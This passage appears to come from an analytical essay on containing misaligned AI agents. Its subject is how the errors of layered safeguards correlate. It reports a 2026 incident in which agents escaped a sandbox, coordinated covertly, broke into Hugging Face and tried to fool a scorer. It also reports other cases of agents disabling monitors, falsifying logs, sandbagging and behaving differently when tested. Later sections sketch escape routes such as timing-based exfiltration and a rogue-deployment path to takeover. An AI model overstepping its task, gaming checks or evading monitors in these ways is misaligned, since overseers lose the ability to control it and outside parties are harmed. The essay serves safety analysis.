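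The nine judges were each wrong about 32% of the time and all wrong at once 5.1% of the time, which would fit a shared part, *b*, of about 16%. This is only a rough guide to *b* in practice, because real panels have many causes of error that affect some members and not others. Still, the 10% in the earlier example doesn't look pessimistic.

Comparing models two at a time can underestimate how often they all fail together. Suppose three checkers each miss half of the bad reports, and any two of them both miss a quarter, as they would if their errors were independent. The share of bad reports that gets past all three could still be as low as zero or as high as a quarter. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a gap of this kind among 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while estimates from the correlations between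 pairs predicted just over 2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but even 3% is above the prediction.

Some pairs of models seem to err independently. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that the error patterns of Claude and Gemini correlated at only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while most of the other models correlated at around 0.90. But in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 across 568 forecasting questions. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Two models may therefore check each other well on one kind of work and badly on another. A company has to measure the correlation on the work it wants checked. None of these studies measured how often models miss the same sabotage.

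Disagreement among models can reveal errors that a majority vote would miss. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A company that sent every disagreement to a lawyer would catch nearly all the errors, although the lawyer might have to review many questions.

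### Which alignment techniques fail under the same conditions?

Developers also combine several kinds of training, hoping that one will make up for another's weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and asked which of seven conditions could make each one fail.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way developers train models today. In the first, people rate the model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. In the second, another AI model does the rating. In the third, weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the stronger one learns what the supervisor meant. These techniques share almost all their failure conditions, so a developer who uses all three has much less than three layers of protection. If a model starts to fake good behaviour early in training, all three may end up rewarding the pretence.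 All three also depend on answers being easier to judge than to produce, and on good behaviour carrying over to situations that training did not cover.

Two other techniques complement each other better. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. This could expose a model that is faking, but only if the debaters do not collude. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's internal activity that go with traits such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens those patterns. It isn't vulnerable to collusion, but a model that became deceptive early might learn to fool it. Together the two would cover nearly everything on the list. Both still depend on training carrying over safely to new situations. So do all the other techniques except Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and answers questions without pursuing goals. Dung and Mai expect it to be substantially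 less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

This analysis is exploratory and based on argument, not experiment. It also doesn't estimate how likely each condition is, though one shared condition that occurs matters more than six that don't. Nobody has yet shown that debate works when training a leading model.

Dung and Mai left containment methods out of their comparison, but called them promising because they differ so much from training. This seems right for spending caps and withheld passwords, which don't depend on what the model learned. It is less clear for a checking model that shares the agent's training, and perhaps its blind spots. A crude limit on what the agent can do may therefore add more as a backup to alignment than a sophisticated monitor, although the monitor can detect many things that the limit allows.

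### What if the model looks for the gap?

All these calculations treat failures as accidents, but some people who work on AI safety object that a misaligned model may not fail by accident. They compare the problem to computer security. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file. If noise damages the file, the number almost certainly stops matching. But someone who alters the file on purpose can calculate a new number, so the checksum gives no protection.

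The company's three safeguards might miss 0.1% of accidental failures because none of them checks a certain kind of settings file. Ordinary bugs seldom occur there, but a scheming agent that knew about the gap would put its flaw there every time, so its chance of success would be close to 100%. An agent that didn't know could try different places. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and the company blocks the attempts it catches but keeps using the agent, the agent has about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 2,000 attempts. Withdrawing the agent after the first alarm would keep that chance near 0.1%, so the company's response to an alarm can matter more than the quality of the alarm.

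The objection is strong against safeguards that work by catching most failures. It is weaker against limits that take away an ability altogether, since an agent can't use a password it doesn't have, however often it tries, though it may find another way in. Some engineering also plans for deliberate attacks as well as random faults. Digital signatures exist because checksums don't stop a forger, and work on the Byzantine generals problem assumes that traitors will behave in the worst possible way. But that work also assumes that only a few participants are traitors, and it gives no reason to believe this of AI models. Agents may also help each other get past the safeguards, as some did in an incident in July 2026.

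How much this matters depends on why a model misbehaves. If Greenblatt is right that current agents hide failures out of habit, they mostly aren't looking for gaps, and the arithmetic with a shared cause is a reasonable guide. But training them against a check can reinforce behavior that gets past it, even if they aren't looking for gaps. For a model that may be scheming, a company shouldn't multiply failure rates. It should ask whether any single route gets past every safeguard, and assume that the model will find it if one exists.

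### Teams of agents that leave safety to each other

Multiplication also requires each safeguard to work as well in a group as it does alone. Experiments in 2026 suggest that AI agents often work less well in a group.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve jobs both to single agents and to teams running on the same model. Ten were consulting proposals for situations taken from real US enforcement cases, such as a bank that wants to earn more from its loans. The other two were programs, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In every job, the client's business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour.

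With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams met the business goals better than single agents did but met the ethical criteria less well. People rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. On ethics, the teams averaged 0.38 out of 1 and the single agents 0.72. Single agents refused the work more often, but this explained only about 22% of the gap in an automatic grader's scores.

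The records of the teams' work suggest two reasons. First, managers divided the job into pieces, and an agent assigned only to write financial projections did not consider whether the whole proposal was ethical. Second, when an agent raised a concern by email, its colleagues often ignored it and left it out of later messages. Reviewers in the software teams didn't solve the problem either, because they tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

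With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared on the consulting and sepsis tasks but remained on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two OpenAI models, but this is weak evidence that those models make safe teams, because one scored low on ethics even when working alone and the other was bad at following the teamwork instructions.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) followed this up in November in *Aligning AI Teams*, which tested five Claude models and ran most combinations of model and team about 30 times. Each software team had one manager and eight coders. For the sepsis task, the team had to write a program that would catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, catching 95% of them would cost an average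 of at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

Teams of agents sacrificed the patients more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams' share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than single agents'. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A company can't predict how a team will behave from the model's ability or from how it behaves alone.

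Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the effect seen when bystanders each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. The link was much weaker on the news task, so diffusion of responsibility is probably not the whole explanation.

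Many obvious remedies did not work reliably. The researchers had coders review each other's work, added special reviewers, and sent everything to the manager for approval. They also tried the same reviews with instructions to look for safety problems, and told every coder to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole program. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task, but not consistently.

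Making one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file, worked better. Averaged over the models, this raised the catch rate for sepsis cases by 26 percentage points, slightly more than the 24-point gap between teams and single agents. Having the manager write a safety document before dividing up the work raised the rate by 15 points. Using both raised it by 32 points and was the most reliable option, although it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

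These teams had no saboteur, and single agents were the standard of good behaviour, so the study shows how a team can recover the safety of one agent, not how to exceed it. It does show that *p* can rise as a company adds safeguards. Three reviewers might each miss 10% of failures when working alone but 20% when they rely on each other. Together they would then miss 0.8%, eight times the 0.1% the company calculated. They would do worse than one reviewer working alone only if each missed more than 46%. An open agency splits a job much as these teams do, so it also needs a human or AI who is responsible for the whole result and has the power to change it.

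### Testing the safeguards together

A company can test whether its safeguards are independent instead of assuming it, by planting 10,000 hidden failures in the agent's work and counting how many get past every safeguard. If the safeguards' misses are independent, it should find about ten. If a tenth of each safeguard's misses have a shared cause, it should find about 107, and can then look for what those have in common. This also tests the safeguards under the conditions in which they will be used, including any reliance on each other that those conditions produce.

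The method becomes impractical when failures have to be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. They thought the other arguments for independence were too weak to justify assuming it. To be 95% confident that a set of safeguards lets through fewer than one failure in a million, a company would need about three million test cases with no joint misses. The planted failures would also have to resemble the real ones, so Leike's doubts about red teams apply here too. A few thousand tests may be plenty for bugs that waste an afternoon, but testing cannot give a company enough confidence about a failure it could not survive even once. The company must then either keep the agent from being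 able to cause that failure or have other grounds for trusting the model.

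## What did the containment failures of 2026 show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking computer systems without authorisation. The incident is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a long technical report and let outside researchers read the agents' records.

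### A test environment with several barriers

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent shows it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, several measures should have contained the agents. Each one worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, and network controls outside the sandbox were a further barrier. OpenAI also meant each agent to work alone, and security software watched the research network for suspicious activity.

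The evaluations ran without several safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents also lacked the standard instructions that tell a model to stay within its task, and no second model reviewed risky actions before they happened. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they covered many training runs and most internal coding work, not these evaluations.

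The remaining barriers were less independent than they looked. Keeping agents separate from each other and blocking their internet access both depended on one internal service that all the agents shared, so a single failure there could defeat both barriers. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping controls that do not depend on each other.

### Alarms that did not stop the run

In May, the agents began leaving each other messages during training, and by the end of the month some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the run could continue.

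In early July, the agents overloaded the shared service and caused an outage. This time OpenAI took the service offline, closed the gap it had found and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. But the people leading the response did not understand how much the agents had been cooperating. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found other ways to talk to each other and reach the internet.

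Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, later reconstructed what happened next with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used the new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, gaining control of parts of its live systems and copying some private data.

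Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later, without knowing who was responsible. Most of the agents had stopped by then. A large share of them, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. The remaining activity shifted to OpenAI's research systems and continued until an alarm on 19 July. OpenAI linked the two break-ins the next day.

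### An attack that could not improve the score

The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more time were also more likely to end up on the board.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to get information about an automated scorer. Early reports had said the agents were trying to steal the answers, but they already had a way to work those out. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI had never switched on that check, and the agents could have submitted the answers they had and received full marks.

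Many of the agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. Some declined to join for that reason, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board took part. Some also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt at the test, because the results might help the others.

Wijk and colleagues also found agents running small trials of falsifying the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people, and the trials were easy to spot. OpenAI's technical report is more reassuring. It states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two findings may refer to different records. Either way, the software company's checker is useful only if the agent cannot alter the log of its commands.

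### Would the missing monitors have stopped it?

OpenAI says that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One reasoned that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope."

But OpenAI is describing an improved system that it tested on an incident its designers had already studied. While investigating, the company had adjusted its monitors to recognise the kinds of behaviour it had found. A monitor nearly always looks good on the case that prompted its design. The next incident may look different, and agents that wanted to hide from people might not write down their plans so plainly.

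An alarm also has to lead to a decision. The one on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in but led to no decision. OpenAI has since set a rule that staff should pause the work if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under that rule, a day's warning would probably have been enough.

After the incident, OpenAI also built a test to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task. With the instructions and software that customers get, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. This is good news but not clearly a success for containment, because an instruction to stay within bounds restrains only a model inclined to follow it. The result suggests that the model's good behaviour depended heavily on how OpenAI set it up.

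A hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the incident either. One agent started the main message board, and more than 50 others were using it within hours. If only one agent in a hundred had been willing to start a board, a test with tens of thousands of agents would still have included hundreds of willing agents.

### What the outside investigators could not examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The company limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material they read dated from 7 July or later. That period excluded the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well the safeguards worked.

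The last exclusion matters most here because it means the investigation neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's claims about what its monitors and other safeguards would have caught.

Within those limits, the investigators had good access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and arranged the second and third visits after they pointed out gaps in the data. The investigators estimate that they saw a bit over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. But they couldn't run the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had closed off access to it, and they had to request data from OpenAI rather than retrieve it themselves. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the published version, but the investigators state that nothing important to their conclusions was lost except where they noted it. They took no payment but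 accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing for the analysis.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The reading agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case they failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the reading agents lied to them, but doubt they would have noticed.

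The counts of agents and messages are probably reliable, since they come largely from the message board itself. The account of what the agents wanted is less certain, although the reasoning quoted from many different agents is consistent. People increasingly need to use one model to find out what another has done, which is a problem for containment in general as well as for these investigators.

### Bad containment or a bad model?

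One reading is that OpenAI applied containment badly, so the incident reveals little about containment done well. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI escapes the sandbox* (2026) quotes Steven Wolfe-Pereira, who heads a network for AI governance, blaming the way organisations oversee advanced AI rather than the technology itself. A lot of what OpenAI did supports this reading. It tested unusually capable hacking agents without its best monitors, connected them all to one service, and restarted the test without understanding what had gone wrong. A different setup, such as machines with no network connection, would have removed the access that the attack relied on, though it would also have made it harder to supply the agents with the software they needed.

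The other reading is that the model is at fault, because agents pursuing a score will find any safeguard that is badly applied. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in Fortune (2026) that people had long expected such behaviour and that the best scientists still don't know how to prevent it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point in July about OpenAI's decision to pause another internal deployment and add safeguards. He approves of containment as an extra layer of defence but thinks a model that gets around its restrictions whenever it can is misaligned in the most basic sense.

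The first reading doesn't fully explain the failures, because repairs and testing didn't prevent them. OpenAI repaired the shared service in early July, and the agents found new gaps in it almost at once. OpenAI had also tested the sandbox beforehand, but the agents got past it by combining flaws that nobody had known about. A company can't fix flaws it doesn't know about, although it can add another barrier behind them.

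The same model's behaviour varied a great deal with its instructions, the difficulty of its task, the time it had and the messages it received from other agents. This suggests that the second explanation is incomplete, since on its own it implies that the model should misbehave wherever it has the chance. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but its scruple was weak enough that it went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

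Impossible tasks cannot fully explain the failures either. *AI agents went rogue again*, an article in Scientific American, describes tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents contacted real people with malicious files. The agents did not break out of their sandboxes. The institute had deliberately given them internet access, and it had no monitoring designed to watch them in real time. Some of its instructions were faulty, but in some runs the agents overstepped them even though they could have completed the task as intended.

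The two readings are also hard to separate, because the leaky test environment helped to produce the badly behaved model by giving it practice in defeating containment during training. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes cheated during training by breaking into parts of their environment, and that the training had rewarded them for it. Such attempts became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model. That model had also trained during the weeks when the first message board and the route to the internet were open.

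The first reading is probably right about what would have prevented this particular attack, and the second about why ordinary security gaps led to a break-in at another company. The incident is weak evidence about the best containment anyone could build, but stronger evidence about what companies actually build, since OpenAI has more money, expertise and reason to be careful than nearly anyone else who runs such agents. In September, OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved either alignment or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reported.

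### How close was this to a takeover?

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity after the investigation, gave the most alarming assessment. She wrote that, compared with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Earlier cases typically involved one agent editing a test to make it pass. In this incident, hundreds of agents worked together for days on general ways to defeat the scoring and hide what they had done.

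In the path Cotra has in mind, agents inside an AI company would first set up a rogue deployment, a group of agents that keeps running without the company's knowledge or permission. They would then weaken the monitoring and bring in newer, more capable models, while the company handed more and more of its work to them. Cotra thinks the leading agents will probably be able to set up a rogue deployment within about six months. She also thinks there may not be another warning this clear, because later groups could hide better.

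The six months refer only to the rogue deployment, so readers who asked how AI systems could take over so soon without robot armies or other obvious means of seizing physical power partly missed the point. A better objection is that the agents may not have been seeking power. They were trying very hard to finish a task, and communicating, hiding evidence and tampering with the scorer were useful for that. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents noted that their logins had stopped working and decided to wait.

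Cotra accepts that these agents were not trying very hard to hide from people or pursue a long-term plan, but argues that they easily could have if their goal had required it. This seems right about their abilities, but "more than halfway" suggests a known distance, and nobody knows how much harder the remaining steps are. Cooperating to fool a scorer that will never be switched on is a long way from controlling a company whose staff are trying to shut the agents down. The estimate is best read as a judgement of how quickly the behaviour has worsened, from someone who has read more of the evidence than most. The agents broke into two companies even if, as the milder interpretation holds, they only wanted a score.

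### The 44 incidents and the 19 cases

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, with those companies' participation. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but seemed far from able to make one that could survive a determined effort to shut it down.

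In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR also collected 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone about it, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR judged that routine monitoring could catch all 44 incidents if companies applied it.

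This is encouraging but somewhat circular, because METR could list only incidents that someone had noticed. The "if" also mattered, since OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running on the July tests. In October, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had gone further, weakening internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it.

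The other collection is OpenAI's own. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website that had at first refused it access. An automated system grading the agent's work did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the responses correct. In another, an agent paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September.

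Containment stopped few of the incidents described in detail, but it detected more. The hospital website's access controls delayed the agent but did not keep it out. OpenAI's security tools raised alarms on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and the last two led the company to shut something down. Hugging Face noticed the intruders and removed them. The UK institute's sandboxes held, although the agents did not need to break out of them to cause trouble. In most of OpenAI's 19 cases, detection came too late to limit anything. In the latest, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports, and the case was public within ten days. That fits OpenAI's statement that it has extended its monitoring, though it is only one case.

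### Why there is no failure rate

The published record of these incidents doesn't show how often containment fails. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened, and the record contains neither.

The publicly known failures are a selected sample. OpenAI's reporting scheme is voluntary, and Forlini (2026) notes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the company can still keep cases to itself. It had already withheld one in which its agents took over a German wiki to use as a message board. After outside researchers made this public, OpenAI said it had considered the case similar to ones it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. METR chose its 18 incidents from more than 100 instances of cheating because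 they seemed the most interesting. Of the 24 incidents from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more detail than its competitors.

A single entry can also cover very different amounts of misbehaviour. One of OpenAI's cases covers 27 instances of a model leaving itself notes about not being subservient to people, while the Hugging Face attack involved 700 agents. A company that improves its monitoring will find more incidents, so a rising count may mean containment is getting better.

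The other half of the calculation is just as hard, because nobody has published how many tasks these companies' agents carried out in the same months, or how often a safeguard stopped one. Even for the July test, where about 1,200 agents used the main message board, OpenAI withheld some of the figures, so the total is known only to be at least tens of thousands.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. These researchers would be able to run the models involved and search the training data, which Wijk and colleagues could not do. A complete log would show how many failures are known, but companies would still need to plant failures to estimate how many others went unnoticed.

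## Does containment stop working once models are abler than people?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were better at hacking than most people, but people could still read what the agents had written and see that the attack was outside their task. The oldest objection to relying on containment is that people will not always be able to do this. A model more capable than the people containing it may find a way out that they don't foresee or notice.

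The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a careful version of the argument in *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, in the seventh essay of the series. He argues that a model goes rogue if its best option for doing so looks better to it than its best option for cooperating. Containment removes the rogue options or makes them less likely to succeed. He distinguishes rogue options that people could not have thought of in advance from those they could not recognise as harmful even while the model carries them out.

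Suppose the software company's agent wants to smuggle out a password. It varies the pauses between its requests to the test database, and an outside program reads the password from the pauses. Nobody at the company had thought to prevent this, but an engineer who noticed the odd rhythm could still work out that something was wrong and stop the agent. Now suppose the agent rewrites the encryption code to make it faster. The engineer could read every line of the new code and still approve it, because it has a weakness that follows from mathematics nobody else has discovered.

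The argument is that people can close off an option in advance only if someone has thought of it. Otherwise, they can stop the model partway only if they recognise what it is doing. As models become abler, they have more options that get past both defences, and eventually one of those will be enough for a catastrophe. Once a model has such an option, people cannot contain it on their own. Carlsmith quotes Bostrom as saying of a boxed superintelligence that "sooner or later, it will out."

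AI models can already find ways into a network that its designers missed. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated company network whose design had gone through a security review. Both models found a way in, although the builders had not planted one. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The result shows that a competent review can leave a route open, but it doesn't show that a defender watching the network would have missed the attack.

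Overseers may also fail to stop harmful actions they would recognise. If the company checks a random 10% of the agent's actions, and the agent needs only three actions to do serious harm, the company has a 73% chance of checking none of them. The agent might also finish before anyone reads the alarm. Carlsmith considers these problems less fundamental, because a company with a trustworthy automated checker can mostly solve them by spending more on computing power. But more computing power doesn't help if the checker would approve the harmful action anyway.

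### What does "roughly human-level" mean?

People who favour containment often say it suits models of roughly human-level ability, which suggests a model about as good as a competent person at everything. No such model exists. By late 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had found that AI systems were competitive with human experts in a growing number of fields. Carlsmith writes of "human-level-ish" systems and expects their abilities to be lopsided.

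A model's average ability across fields is of little use to people designing safeguards. Suppose a model is far better than any expert at finding software flaws, about as good as a graduate student at planning experiments, and worse than a shop manager at running a business for a year. Its average ability might be about human level, but its sandbox has to withstand its hacking. Its weakness at business would matter only if a takeover required business skill and the model could not find a way around that.

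For containment, it is more useful to call a model roughly human-level if its overseers can still recognise every strategy that would let it do catastrophic harm, including in its strongest fields. Carlsmith says something close to this. If people can detect all the strategies available to a model, they no longer have to worry about superhuman strategies, only about checking enough actions quickly enough. By this definition, a model could be superhuman at chess or protein design and still count as containable, while one that was superhuman only at hiding flaws in code might not.

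### The containment window

The containment window is the range of ability in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe if left free, but safeguards can still stop it. A model below this range is too weak to take over even without safeguards, and once a model is above it, safeguards can no longer stop it.

Suppose that ability could be measured in points, and that the weakest model able to take over an unprotected world has 200. Sensible safeguards, such as monitoring by other models and planting temptations to see whether the model takes them, raise the requirement to 225. These numbers are invented, since nobody has such a scale, but we can use them to ask how long the extra 25 points would last, and so how much the width of the window matters.

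| Rate of progress | Time from 200 to 225 points |
|---|---|
| 1 point a month | 25 months |
| 5 points a month | 5 months |
| 5 points a month at first, with the rate doubling every two months | just under 3 months |
| 25 points a month | 1 month |

The third row may be the most realistic, because the main reason to use models inside the window is to have them do research. If they also speed up AI development in general, they shorten the period in which anyone can safely use them.

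Models also arrive in steps. A company that gains five points a month and trains a new model every six months moves up 30 points at a time. It could go from a model with 198 points to one with 228 and never have one inside the window. If the steps fall at random, the chance of this is one in six.

A few months may still be enough to do a great deal. Ten thousand agents working for five months put in more than 4,000 years of work, though the work may not be good. The window also stays open until someone trains a more capable model, so a company that was able to stop at 210 points would have as long as it liked. Safeguards are also useful before the window opens. A model with 180 points couldn't take over, but it could sabotage the safety research on its successor, and catching it would make later models safer.

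Widening the window probably gets harder each time. The first safeguards have to hold against a model with 200 points, but getting from 225 to 250 requires safeguards that hold against a model with 225, which is better at finding their flaws. Some researchers therefore expect more from alignment work, where developers deal mostly with data and training methods instead of an opponent. That advantage disappears if the model is already hiding its aims during training.

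### How large is the safety margin?

A company that uses a model inside the window needs to know how far the model is from the edge. Leike argues in *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?* that nobody can tell. The margin depends on how hard it would be for the model to get past the safeguards, and measuring that requires knowing both how able the model is and how hard it was trying when the company tested it. If the company puts its model at 210 points and the limit at 225, it believes it has a margin of 15 points. If the model held back during testing and is really at 230, it is already past the limit, but the company would see the same test results.

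Leike accepts that the problem is easier than alignment in some ways. The red team only has to estimate whether the model could escape, not make it succeed. For some kinds of escape, the team can set a task with a clear result, such as retrieving a hidden file without setting off the monitor. Sabotaging research has no such clear result, so a poor performance may mean that the model can't do it or that the team didn't get the model to try.

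Leike also describes how the monitor and the test could fail together. A monitor trained on examples that people labelled may miss whatever those people would have missed. The red team is also human, so it may never think to try those things. The safeguards could then pass every test and still be vulnerable to exactly the options Carlsmith worries about.

Models that suspect a test make the margin still harder to measure. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of the tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering the possibility is different from being convinced of it, and a model that had the same suspicion during real work might behave well there too. The company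 needs to know whether the suspicion changes what the model does.

Containment seems to stop working for at least one model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and tested one change of wording on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the effect is general, a company that tests Fable 5.2 in an obviously artificial setting will think it several times more honest than it is.

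Anthropic has looked for the same thing in its models, using tools that read their internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports the company's finding that in 43% of its audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The figure for earlier models was between 32% and 36%. As cheema fairly complains, Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

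A model that wrongly thinks it is in a test can do more harm than it otherwise would. In July 2026, during AISI's hacking tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend counting such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even if the model says it believes nothing is real.

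Containment is meant to avoid some of these difficulties by assuming that the model is hostile, so its behaviour in tests of honesty hardly matters. But containment still relies on tests of ability, and a model that recognises such a test could do badly on purpose.

### How near are today's models to the limit?

AISI's December work is the most direct evidence on whether monitoring gets weaker as models improve. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes an experiment in which AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 escaped the least protected sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

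That figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. Most of the protection in this experiment therefore came from the model's refusals, which are closer to alignment than to containment. The results also don't show a steady decline in containment, since the newest model AISI tested, code-named Derwent, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

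A monitor that can read the model's reasoning should do better, but models need to write down less and less of it. Phoenix reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed six-minute problems. At OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that models that were better at predicting text could do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, could also give a model more control over what it wrote. They call their measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

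In May, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI systems was likely to change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some properties that monitoring depends on were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

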